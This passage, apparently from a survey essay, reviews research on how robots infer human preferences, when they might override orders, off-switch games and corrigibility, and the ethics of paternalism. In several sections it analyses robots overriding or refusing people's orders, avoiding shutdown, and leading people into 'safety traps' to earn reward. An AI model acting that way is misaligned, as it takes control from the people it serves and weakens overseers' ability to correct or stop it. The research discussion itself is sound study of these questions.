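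Without the near-rational starting point, the second version earned 2.6 per cent. Yet it was better at predicting behaviour. For a person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions on new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that earned far more. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The network had found a planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour well but were useless for helping the person. That a robot predicts a person well is therefore poor evidence that it knows what they want.

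The neural network itself also lowered the scores. When an exact planner replaced it, the rewards inferred from the perfect planner earned 98.1 per cent, up from about 87. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids modelling the planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. Its results were close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and it also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. However, the method requires the people it helps to behave like those in the training data.

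A home robot has no obvious source for the known rewards. Researchers can set them in a game, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does for a server who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, but nobody has set the woman's rewards for clearing her table. To infer them from what she says or does, researchers first need a theory of her biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because, they warn, experimenters with a wrong theory "would remain deluded" about what people want.

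### Testing by intervention

A robot could also change the situation and watch how the person reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. Suppose the gripper holds the left bottle 40 per cent of the time, but the woman remembers a quarter of its failures as successes. To her, it seems to hold the bottle 55 per cent of the time (40 plus a quarter of the remaining 60). She will choose exactly like an unbiased user whose gripper really does hold it 55 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart better than chance, however long it watches. A robot arm can usually feel a bottle fall, so this result matters most for outcomes that only the person can judge, such as comfort.

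*Confirmation bias* is different, because the person discounts failures more heavily the surer they already are that an option works. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was already confident keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues derive how many forced failures are needed for a single further choice to reveal the bias with as small an error as the designer likes. Their proof requires the observer to know the form of the bias and to keep the user on the failing option during the test, although they extend the approach to tests that don't force the user's choices. In the woman's kitchen, the robot would have to drop her bottle on purpose repeatedly to find out whether it may correct her, which would be a worse imposition than most of the corrections the test might justify.

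### When the human model is slightly wrong

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between a person's real and predicted behaviour, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

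When movements are continuous, however small an error the designer allows in the model, there could be a person who stays within it but whose inferred reward is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing the behaviour at exactly the movements in the data. In their example, a person with one extreme kind of reward is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to make the single recorded movement, or one extremely close to it. The robot therefore fails to recognise that the recorded movement is strong evidence for that reward.

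Real people are unlikely to err so conveniently, and the good result rules such cases out. It assumes that the behaviour and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, once an increase in a reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase never makes it more attractive again. Then

expected reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error,

where a larger c means that behaviour points more sharply to one reward. Halving the model's error halves this limit.

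Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled play, then moved the robot's model in steps from a near-perfect player towards that policy. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model improved. Only the small error at the end was guaranteed, because by then the model matched the policy that produced the data. However, the experiment inferred only one number in one game, and the analysis assumes that the data single out one true reward, so it doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

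*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit, and finds that very mild departures can cause very large errors. Hong and colleagues also find that the worst case is terrible. The two papers differ on how reassuring the milder cases are, and there is too little data from real people to settle the question.

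A model can also contain the wrong kind of bias. Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and found that a robot that treated them as noisily rational could infer their rewards less accurately than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the robot's estimate of its strength was only approximate. A robot can even learn more from a correctly modelled bias than from perfect rationality. In their driving example, a driver who plans ahead merges and stays in lane whatever speed they prefer, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like to go fast, so the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals their preference.

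People who are still learning cause a related difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner about whom the robot knows only that their average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The robot can eventually identify the learner's best option by assuming that it is whatever they chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is unless the robot can assume more, such as that the learner becomes noisily rational. The robot needs to know how much better an option is to decide whether the left bottle is worth the risk of a fall.

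### Whether there is a true preference to find

All these methods assume that the woman has a true reward. The economist Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, disputes this. They argue that economists who try to "purify" choices of error imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person's faulty psychology, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. With unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning power, this person might still want the cake more when it is in front. There would then be no error to remove, and perhaps no fact about which they really prefer. If the woman's choice between bottles also depends on how they are arranged, any true reward the robot infers may come only from its own assumptions.

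The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that many alleged biases are mistakes, because they often suit the environments in which people use them. For example, people tend to think that heads-heads-tails is more likely than three heads in a row. The two are equally likely in exactly three tosses of a fair coin, but in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and three heads in a row in only 3, so the intuition suits someone who watches a longer run. The robot's standard for a good grasp could be too narrow in the same way. A person may reach for the left bottle, even though it is harder to grip, because it is close to the table's edge and a grandchild could knock it off.

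Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to judge people's interests when their choices are inconsistent, have replies that don't assume an inner rational agent. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They would leave out choices where there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This rule gives no ranking of cake and fruit for the cafeteria customer. A robot that followed it could correct the woman's grasp if she had clearly misjudged the distance, but not if her choices merely varied. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Sugden and his co-authors that what people would prefer without certain errors is evidence of what is good for them, so economists can ask about it whether or not people have a hidden rational self.

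I find these replies persuasive for clear misunderstandings, but they still require someone to decide what counts as one.

*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes a similar limit for brain data, which might help to distinguish addiction or failures of self-control from genuine preferences. It argues that such data can inform policy only with a valid measure, an identifiable model of decisions, an explicit standard of welfare and attention to the institutions that would use the data, and that they cannot replace the argument about what welfare is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI assistants should aim to live up to the ideal of a good assistant rather than to match preferences.

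### Asking, waiting and watching again

The woman can also tell the robot why she wants the left bottle. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that when two possible worlds would produce the same records of a person but call for different actions, any method that relies only on those records is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A reliable statement of preference can distinguish the two worlds. If she says she wants to read the label, the robot can rule out a slip of the hand.

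But what people say about themselves isn't always reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values, and that people partly overlook their own biases. In another study they cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A robot that asks a leading question could therefore lead a person to give a reason they didn't have before, and then record it as theirs.

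Later regret seems to be good but imperfect evidence of a mistake, as with the smoker who wishes to quit. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a theory of welfare that judges changes in people's preferences by their *second-order preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. This works only if the second-order preferences don't shift along with the preferences they are used to judge. After months of corrections, the woman might choose the safer bottle and approve of that choice, so her approval would no longer be an independent check on the robot. Regret also depends on luck, since she may regret a risk that was worth taking if the bottle breaks, and may never regret a careless one if it holds.

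The robot can also give her information and see whether she chooses differently. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that infers a person's rewards and biases together from their reactions to advice. With simulated people who planned day trips or managed stock, it got better results for them than methods that learned their rewards and then took over, and it did better when it accounted for their biases. The assistant needs a model of how people respond to advice. In the paper's model, people first pick the best action they can think of, then switch to the suggested one with a probability that depends only on how much better it looks to them.

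Real people may also switch out of politeness or deference to machines, which Nikolaidis and colleagues' measure of adaptability allows for. If the woman takes the right-hand bottle after a warning, she may have learned something or just gone along with the robot. If she keeps taking the left one, she may have good reasons, or she may distrust the robot or discount its warning, as Biechy and colleagues' biased user discounts failures. The robot could stop the warnings for a few evenings and observe which bottle she takes. If she goes back to the left one, she was probably only deferring before, unless she has forgotten the warning.

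## When does overriding a person serve their goals better than obeying?

A robot usually has to respond to an order without much time to find out whether the person means it, and it may infer from its model of the person that the order is a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed when a robot that aims only to satisfy a person's preferences would do so better by disobeying. In theory, such a robot should disobey quite often. Milli and colleagues still advise designers to err towards obedience, because the theory assumes a better human model than any robot is likely to have.

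### Treating orders as evidence

In their supervision model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both have the same reward, so the robot has no competing interests. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The features φ might be a drink's strength, warmth and price, and the weights θ express how much the person cares about each. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the person's orders, which are sometimes wrong. Milli and colleagues mostly study a simplified version in which the robot's actions don't affect the situations it meets later, so each order is a separate decision.

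They define a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it can expect compared with following every order. Autonomy here means the robot's, not the person's. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. Any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey, because whenever it obeys, it earns the same reward as a blindly obedient robot.

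Suppose someone orders coffee from a robot that assigns an 80 per cent probability to their preferring tea. The preferred drink is worth 1 to them, the other is worth 0, and β is 1, so they order the drink they prefer 73 per cent of the time. A coffee order is then 2.718 times as likely from someone who prefers coffee as from someone who prefers tea. One coffee order therefore reduces the odds that they prefer tea from 4:1 to 1.47:1, a probability of about 60 per cent. They are still more likely to prefer tea, so the robot overrides the order and brings tea. If they order coffee again, the probability falls to about 35 per cent, and the robot obeys.

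A *maximum-likelihood* robot ignores its prior and adopts whichever preference makes the orders so far most probable. It brings coffee the first time, because a single coffee order is more probable from a coffee drinker. But it is not always the more obedient of the two, as the last row here shows:

| Orders so far | Probability of preferring tea | Robot that maximizes expected reward | Maximum-likelihood robot |
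|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 60% | Brings tea (overrides) | Brings coffee (obeys) |
| Coffee, coffee | 35% | Brings coffee (obeys) | Brings coffee (obeys) |
| Coffee, coffee, tea | 60% | Brings tea (obeys) | Brings coffee (overrides) |

The first override helps on average, but it does not help people who prefer coffee. No single order can outweigh the robot's prior, so on the first occasion it brings tea whatever the person asks for. Because most people in this position prefer tea, the robot brings the preferred drink 80 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for an obedient robot, which gives it an autonomy advantage of 0.07. All of that gain goes to tea drinkers, who always get tea. Coffee drinkers never get coffee, whereas an obedient robot would have brought it 73 per cent of the time.

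### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot acts on its average estimate of the person's weights, and that its expected reward is never lower than a blindly obedient robot's. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward is its reward under the average weights. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of its options, so any other action it picks must have an expected reward at least as high.

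They also prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Each order from a rational person rules out every set of weights under which a different order would have been better. The latest order is therefore best under all the remaining sets of weights, so it is also best under their average, and the robot obeys. For the converse, suppose the robot never gains anything by departing from an order. It eventually learns the person's weights, provided that its prior did not exclude them, and from then on it would gain by departing from any order that was not the best. Since it never gains by departing, the person must be giving only the best orders.

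Other robots reach the same result if their estimates settle on the true weights. They eventually do as well as a perfectly rational person would have, and they follow an order only when the ordered action is the best one. In the coffee example, the robot's advantage rises towards 0.27, and it ends up ignoring 27 per cent of the orders. The long-run advantage is greater when people make more mistakes, but their mistakes also give the robot poorer evidence, so it takes longer to reach that advantage.

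With this human model, the robot eventually overrides only orders that go against a person's usual pattern. If a woman steers towards the left bottle every evening, the robot would soon fetch it for her, even if she meant to choose another, because it can't tell a regular mistake from a preference. Overriding is therefore easiest to justify when someone's hand slips or they press the wrong button.

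The model also treats preferences as fixed, so a change of mind looks like an error. Suppose our coffee drinker has ordered coffee 15 times and tea 5 times. If they now stop liking coffee, they will have to order tea nine times in a row before the best robot brings it. If they want tea only once, they will get coffee instead.

### What happens when the human model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested maximum-likelihood robots in simulations. In each run, they drew a person's weights at random, and at each step the person chose among 10 actions with 10 random features, with β set at 2. Two actions typically differed in value by three or four points, a gap at which such a person prefers the better action about 85 per cent of the time. The robots earned more than a blindly obedient robot and approached the largest possible advantage, while they became less obedient until they followed only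 the best orders.

The researchers then gave robots the wrong set of features. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than those with the right model, and they still had an advantage over robots that simply followed orders. Robots that lacked features the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had obeyed. The woman who chooses an awkward grip so she can read a bottle's label could easily face this problem. If the robot's model includes grip and distance but not whether the label is readable, her order looks like a bad attempt at something else.

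Missing features can even make it impossible for a robot to obey. Milli and colleagues give an example of three actions with feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). These could be a small weak coffee, a medium one and a large strong one. If the person's weights favour more of everything, the large coffee is best, and if they favour less, the small one is. No weights make the medium coffee the single best choice. A robot with this model will never bring a medium coffee in response to an order, however often someone repeats it, because the model cannot represent wanting a moderate amount.

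A wrong β changes how the robot in the coffee example behaves, but not how the maximum-likelihood robot does. If the robot in the example assumed a β of 5 instead of 1, it would bring coffee only after seven coffee orders in a row. With a β of 0.5, it would obey the first order. The maximum-likelihood robot would act the same way in both cases because the probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by β. A wrong β therefore scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves the best action unchanged.

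Milli and colleagues also like maximum likelihood because it makes a robot obey a noisily rational person's first order whenever some weights would make that order the best choice. This holds as long as the designer allows large enough weights. If some weights favour the ordered action, scaling them up makes the order more than 50 per cent probable. Weights that favour another action can't raise it above 50 per cent, since the other action would be at least as probable. The best-fitting weights are therefore ones that make the order right. A robot that uses its prior offers no such guarantee, as the coffee example shows.

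The robot can use this property to check its own model. It follows the first ten orders regardless and, for each one, works out whether it would have obeyed had that been the first order it received. With an adequate model, it nearly always should have. If it would often have disobeyed, many of the person's orders must look like the medium coffee. The model is then probably missing something, so the robot obeys from then on. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better than those that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

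However, the test conflicts with the advice to include extra features, because more features make it easier to find weights that justify any single order. With ten actions and nine or more features of the kind in these simulations, almost any single order is the best choice under some weights. A robot with such a model would pass the test even if the model lacked the feature that mattered most to the person.

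Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a different gap in the test. Suppose a robot arm's software stores "put the glass down" and "drop the glass" as the same action, which the arm always performs by dropping the glass. Whenever someone asks it to put a glass down, the order matches its prediction, so the robot passes the test and keeps dropping glasses. The test compares the robot's model with the person's orders, so it can't reveal an error in how the robot represents its own actions. Carey's broader objection is that the robot is guaranteed to do at least as well as an obedient one only if its beliefs about the person are correct to begin with, and programming errors can make those beliefs wrong in ways that no number of orders will correct.

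A later method, presented by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, looks for missing features throughout a task. The robot estimates how random a person's behaviour is, along with their preferences. If someone keeps pushing a robot arm down towards the table and the arm's model has no feature for distance from the table, every explanation fits badly. The pushes then look random under the model, so the robot lowers its confidence in its interpretation. Bobu and colleagues tested this with people and a real seven-jointed arm. They acknowledge that a robot can still mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, especially when its model is flexible enough to explain most individual pushes fairly well.

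When a push looks random, the robot has low confidence in it and barely changes its estimate of what the person wants. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it also lets the robot continue with its original plan instead of obeying. Milli and colleagues' rule is safer for the person in this respect, because a robot that finds it can't explain the person's orders starts following them.

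Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience and cope well with inaccurate models. The evidence supports this advice, at least for everyday orders that do little harm. A robot that obeys too much loses a possible advantage, while one that disobeys because of a bad model can leave people worse off than if it had no model. But the simulations give little indication of how large either loss would be in practice, since they used random numbers for the features and preferences and a formula in place of a real person.

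### Whether to let the person stop the robot

In the supervision model, the robot decides after hearing the person's order. A robot can also form its own plan and choose whether to give the person a chance to reject it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can *defer*, by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the person, but it doesn't know U, which might be negative.

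If the person is rational and knows U, the action's value to them, the robot never does worse by deferring, because they will allow the action when it is good for them and stop it when it is bad. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better, however confident the robot is in its plan.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, Alice will accept if the booking would benefit her, and otherwise decline and get 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would benefit her, and the average benefit in that case is 30. Asking is therefore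 worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. The value of asking becomes

0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) + 0.4 × (−20) × ε = 18 − 26ε,

which stays above 10 until ε reaches about 31 per cent. So this uncertain robot should put up with a rather unreliable Alice. Neth also considers a more confident robot, which thinks the value lies between −10 and 90 and is therefore 90 per cent sure that she would benefit. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking a rational Alice is worth only 40.5. The robot stops deferring if she errs more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

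Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of each option for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Their approach implies that deferring beats acting at once when

P(bad) × P(stopped if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(stopped if good) × average gain.

The left-hand side is the harm the person prevents by stopping bad plans, and the right-hand side is the benefit they lose by stopping good ones. If a person approves a bad plan by mistake, the result is no worse than if the robot had acted without asking. A confident robot therefore has little reason to avoid asking someone who agrees to almost everything, but a strong reason to avoid asking someone who rejects good plans out of habit.

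Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a noisily rational person. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when its value rises slightly. A correction is a response that differs from what the robot would have done on its own. The robot defers when Δ is positive, so greater uncertainty favours deferring, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad favours not deferring. If the person pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and the robot would have no reason to prefer deferring.

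They illustrate the case against deferring with an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The right course is fairly clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. If weak hands make a woman's joystick movements erratic, an assistive robot that reads them as evidence of poor judgement will underestimate how well she would answer a question. She could make far fewer errors if the robot asked her aloud or gave her a large button.

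A designer could make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A robot that learns has less reason to defer

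Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a level of uncertainty, but a robot that learns from a person becomes less uncertain as it learns. If the person still makes mistakes, the robot gradually loses its reason to defer to them. The same process increases the autonomy advantage in Milli and colleagues' simulations.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) combine the two settings in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. Their robot learns from a set of choices and then decides whether to propose something new. For example, it learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto by seeing which of two amounts they prefer. They prove that if the person sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it is still uncertain about the person's preferences. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, while a robot that relied on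 a single best estimate never did.

This is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that a single best estimate makes a robot more obedient at first, because that finding concerns whether to obey an order and this one concerns whether to ask. Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot revises its estimate to fit the order it hears. Benavoli and colleagues' robot has finished learning before it decides whether to ask, so if it has no uncertainty left, it expects no benefit from the answer, only the risk of a mistake. A home robot could easily follow direct orders but never ask about the things it does on its own initiative.

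Deferring also differs from listening, because a robot that defers commits itself to doing what Alice says. Neth points out that a rational robot with the usual assumptions never expects to do worse by hearing her answer for free, as long as it can still decide for itself afterwards. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the confident hotel robot values deferring at slightly under 40 and listening at exactly 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she answered. Being asked therefore gives her no say. The coffee robot treats a first order the same way.

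Neth's main objection is that once people can err, the robot's deference depends on its prior. A robot with a strange prior may be so sure of its plan that it treats people's objections as mistakes. The Off-Switch Game was attractive because nobody can write down exactly what people want, so it seemed safer to leave the robot uncertain and let people correct it. But specifying the right prior is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward. This is a serious problem for the idea that uncertainty alone will keep a robot responsive to people, though it matters less for a robot that starts with modest confidence and takes actions people can easily undo.

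*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens when the game lasts many rounds and asking takes effort. If a robot has 100 rounds and the person switches it off in the first, it can do better by staying on and trying a different action. Adding a "wait" response fixes this, since the person can then reject an action without switching the robot off. Long plans are harder to judge than single actions, so people probably make more mistakes about them. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asks before picking up each mug would be unbearable. Freedman and Gleave think a robot that asks when it is truly uncertain is a more sensible goal. They note that the robots that fail the strict test in their examples usually pause or do something cautious instead of continuing with a plan the person has rejected.

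An off switch offers little protection against a faulty robot if the robot can overrule it. Carey describes an action that is worth 2 points to half of all people and −50 to the other half, while a safe alternative is worth 1 to everyone. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program, so it calculates the action's value as 2 or 54 and takes the action whatever anyone says. In one case in 20, a faulty robot is paired with a person whom the action harms. These cases alone lower the average result by 2.5 points, more than people can gain from the robots that work. If the designers build in a stop command that the robot can't overrule, people can get 0.9 points on average by ordering the safe alternative and stopping any robot that disobeys. But the losses return if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown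 module that the robot has no incentive to avoid.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) ranks deference and keeping the off switch available above the task reward. This makes deference an aim in its own right instead of a result of the robot's uncertainty.

### What being overridden costs a person

In both models, the person's order or answer matters only as information about what would be good for them. Milli and colleagues' reward depends on the situation, the robot's action and the person's weights. If two people both prefer tea, but one orders tea and the other orders coffee, bringing each of them tea earns the same reward. In Enoch's terms, the reward can reflect whether people get what they care about, but it includes no value for their having the final word. The proof that disobedience benefits the person therefore depends partly on leaving that value out. Bringing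 tea after the first coffee order has an expected gain of only 0.19, so if being overridden harmed the person by more than that, the robot should have obeyed.

With this change, a weaker form of the theorem would still hold. A robot with a correct model that counted the harm of overriding would do at least as well as an obedient one, since it could always choose to obey. But it would override less often, and obeying even a person who makes mistakes could be best, so it would no longer be true that the best robot always obeys a person only if that person is perfectly rational.

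People in these models also never react to being overridden. They give orders by a fixed rule, so someone who asks for coffee and gets tea is just as likely to ask for coffee the next time. Real people would change their behaviour. Some would learn to order coffee twice in quick succession, and the robot would count the two orders as separate pieces of evidence. Others might give up and order tea, and the robot would conclude that it had been right to bring tea. Both responses make the orders less informative, so the autonomy advantage that Milli and colleagues calculate may never appear. People might also stop using the robot, which the model cannot represent.

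*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates a person who does react to the robot's choices. The robot receives commands of uncertain risk, such as an instruction to carry a crate above its rated capacity. It can comply, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. The person's trust carries over from one step to the next but gradually fades towards a baseline. Trust rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal and falls when complying leads to a safety violation. Kuzmenko and Shvai took the sizes of these effects from people's ratings of written scenes, and they penalized the robot when trust was too high or too low.

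Robots that could not choose to comply with high-risk commands never complied unsafely, and explanations helped maintain trust when they refused. Training with a limit on the number of violations made robots more cautious but somewhat worse at the task. These results show that a robot's best policy can change when people's reactions count, but the reactions come from a formula based on imagined incidents. The environment is also about refusing risky commands, so it provides no direct evidence about how people respond when a robot does something other than what they asked because it thinks it knows what they want.

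### When the robot and the person know different things

So far, human error has been the reason for disobeying, but even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. The woman at the table knows why she wants the left bottle, but she may lack the arm's information about how well its gripper can hold it.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot in this position should sometimes act without asking. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

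| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the person can't tell whether the code is old or new. Their best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and accept on version 2.0, where the average is 2. This gives an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which loses 1 at worst. In both cases, the person is fully rational and the assistant shares their goals.

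One remedy is for the two to talk. Garber and colleagues prove that if either can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. A robot that can fully explain its concern about the gripper can therefore leave the choice to the woman. But giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often. These results describe optimal pairs of strategies, which real people are unlikely to work out, so they are more useful as a warning against simple fixes than as a prediction of how a household robot will behave.

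In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) study unequal information in a setting based on guide dogs, where a dog that sees traffic stays put when its handler orders a step into the road. In their model, the person can tell which actions lead directly to the goal, but only the assistant can tell which actions are harmful. The assistant can carry out an order or block it but can't substitute its own action, so in the terms used here it can refuse but not override. Its reward is 1 for blocking a harmful order and −1 for blocking any other. Its best policy is to obey unless the order is harmful, which doesn't require knowing the person's goal.

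Even this limited power can work against the person. Hornig and Mirsky describe *safety traps*, groups of situations from which no safe action leads to the goal or out of the group. A person in a trap can keep giving orders forever while the assistant blocks every harmful one and earns a reward each time. The assistant therefore gains from leading people into traps and keeping them there. If a safe route to the goal exists at the start, a person who plays well can avoid the traps by insisting on actions that lead to the goal, because the assistant loses a point each time it blocks one. The proof assumes that the hazards don't move and that the assistant never misjudges them.

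The model also divides actions into harmful and harmless, regardless of how much risk a person would accept. A handler who is late for a train might willingly cross a quiet road that the assistant classes as dangerous. The assistant would refuse every time, which is the correct action under its reward.

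## When may a robot refuse a person for their own good?

An assistant that stops a willing handler from crossing a quiet road replaces the handler's standard of acceptable risk with its own, for the handler's benefit. This is paternalism, and philosophers debated when it is permissible long before household robots existed, mostly with governments and doctors in mind.

### Mill, Feinberg and Conly

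John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). According to his *harm principle*, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. It may argue or plead with someone for their own good, but not compel them. Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care more about the result, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong.

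Mill allowed an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. By this standard, a robot arm could hold still long enough to tell the woman at the table that its grip on the left bottle is unreliable. If she still wanted the bottle, the robot would have to pick it up. It would need to know whether anyone else could get hurt and whether she already knew about the danger, which it could often find out by asking.

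In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this exception into a general distinction. *Soft paternalism* permits interference when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* also permits interference with informed, voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind, and doubted that it was really paternalism, since it protects people from things they have not truly chosen. He thought choices could be more or less voluntary, and that they should be more so when the possible harm is more serious or harder to undo. A flustered order to pick up a bottle would be voluntary enough by this standard, but an equally flustered order to fetch a month's supply of sleeping pills might not be.

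A robot's model of a person does not measure whether that person's choices are voluntary. The model of hyperbolic discounting predicts that Alice will eat the doughnut, but she eats it knowingly and without being forced. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* discusses a patient who, in the surgeon Atul Gawande's view, "chose badly" because his choice contradicted the values he professed. It argues that a person can choose against their own values and still act autonomously, and that outsiders find it hard to tell when someone is not exercising autonomy. So if an order conflicts with the values a robot has inferred for a person, the robot has reason to ask about the order, but not yet to refuse it.

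Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She cites psychological evidence that people predictably choose badly by their own standards, and concludes that the state may sometimes stop them, for example by banning cigarettes. She requires the interference to serve people's own long-term goals and to be effective. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be the most efficient measure available.

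Conly's view would let a robot that models biases refuse in more cases than the other views would, but the robot would also need to know more about the person. It would need to know their long-term goals, which it can't infer from behaviour without assumptions about how the person errs. It would also need to weigh the downsides of refusing. Kwon and colleagues' cup-stackers gave up one point on average by choosing the safer tower, and a refusal to help would surely have bothered them more than losing that point.

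Her argument is also about laws, which apply to everyone and which voters can change. She answers the complaint that such laws are insulting partly by saying that everybody makes these mistakes. A robot can't give that answer when it refuses one person because of its model of that person.

A defender of refusals could reply that the harm principle restricts only force, and that a robot that stays still forces nobody. By Mill's standard, a friend who declines to buy someone a drink does nothing wrong. But the friend is exercising their own freedom, whereas a robot's refusal carries out a decision by its designers or its owner. The effect of a refusal also depends on what else the person can do. If a robot won't fetch a drink, someone who can't walk to the fridge has to go without it instead of just losing a minute.

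### Asking to be held to a plan

Some people ask for interference in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Beth, who takes the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, could similarly ask a powered wheelchair each morning to refuse any turn towards the shop. If she tried to turn that way at noon, the wheelchair would act against her present wishes but with her earlier consent, so it is debatable whether this counts as paternalism.

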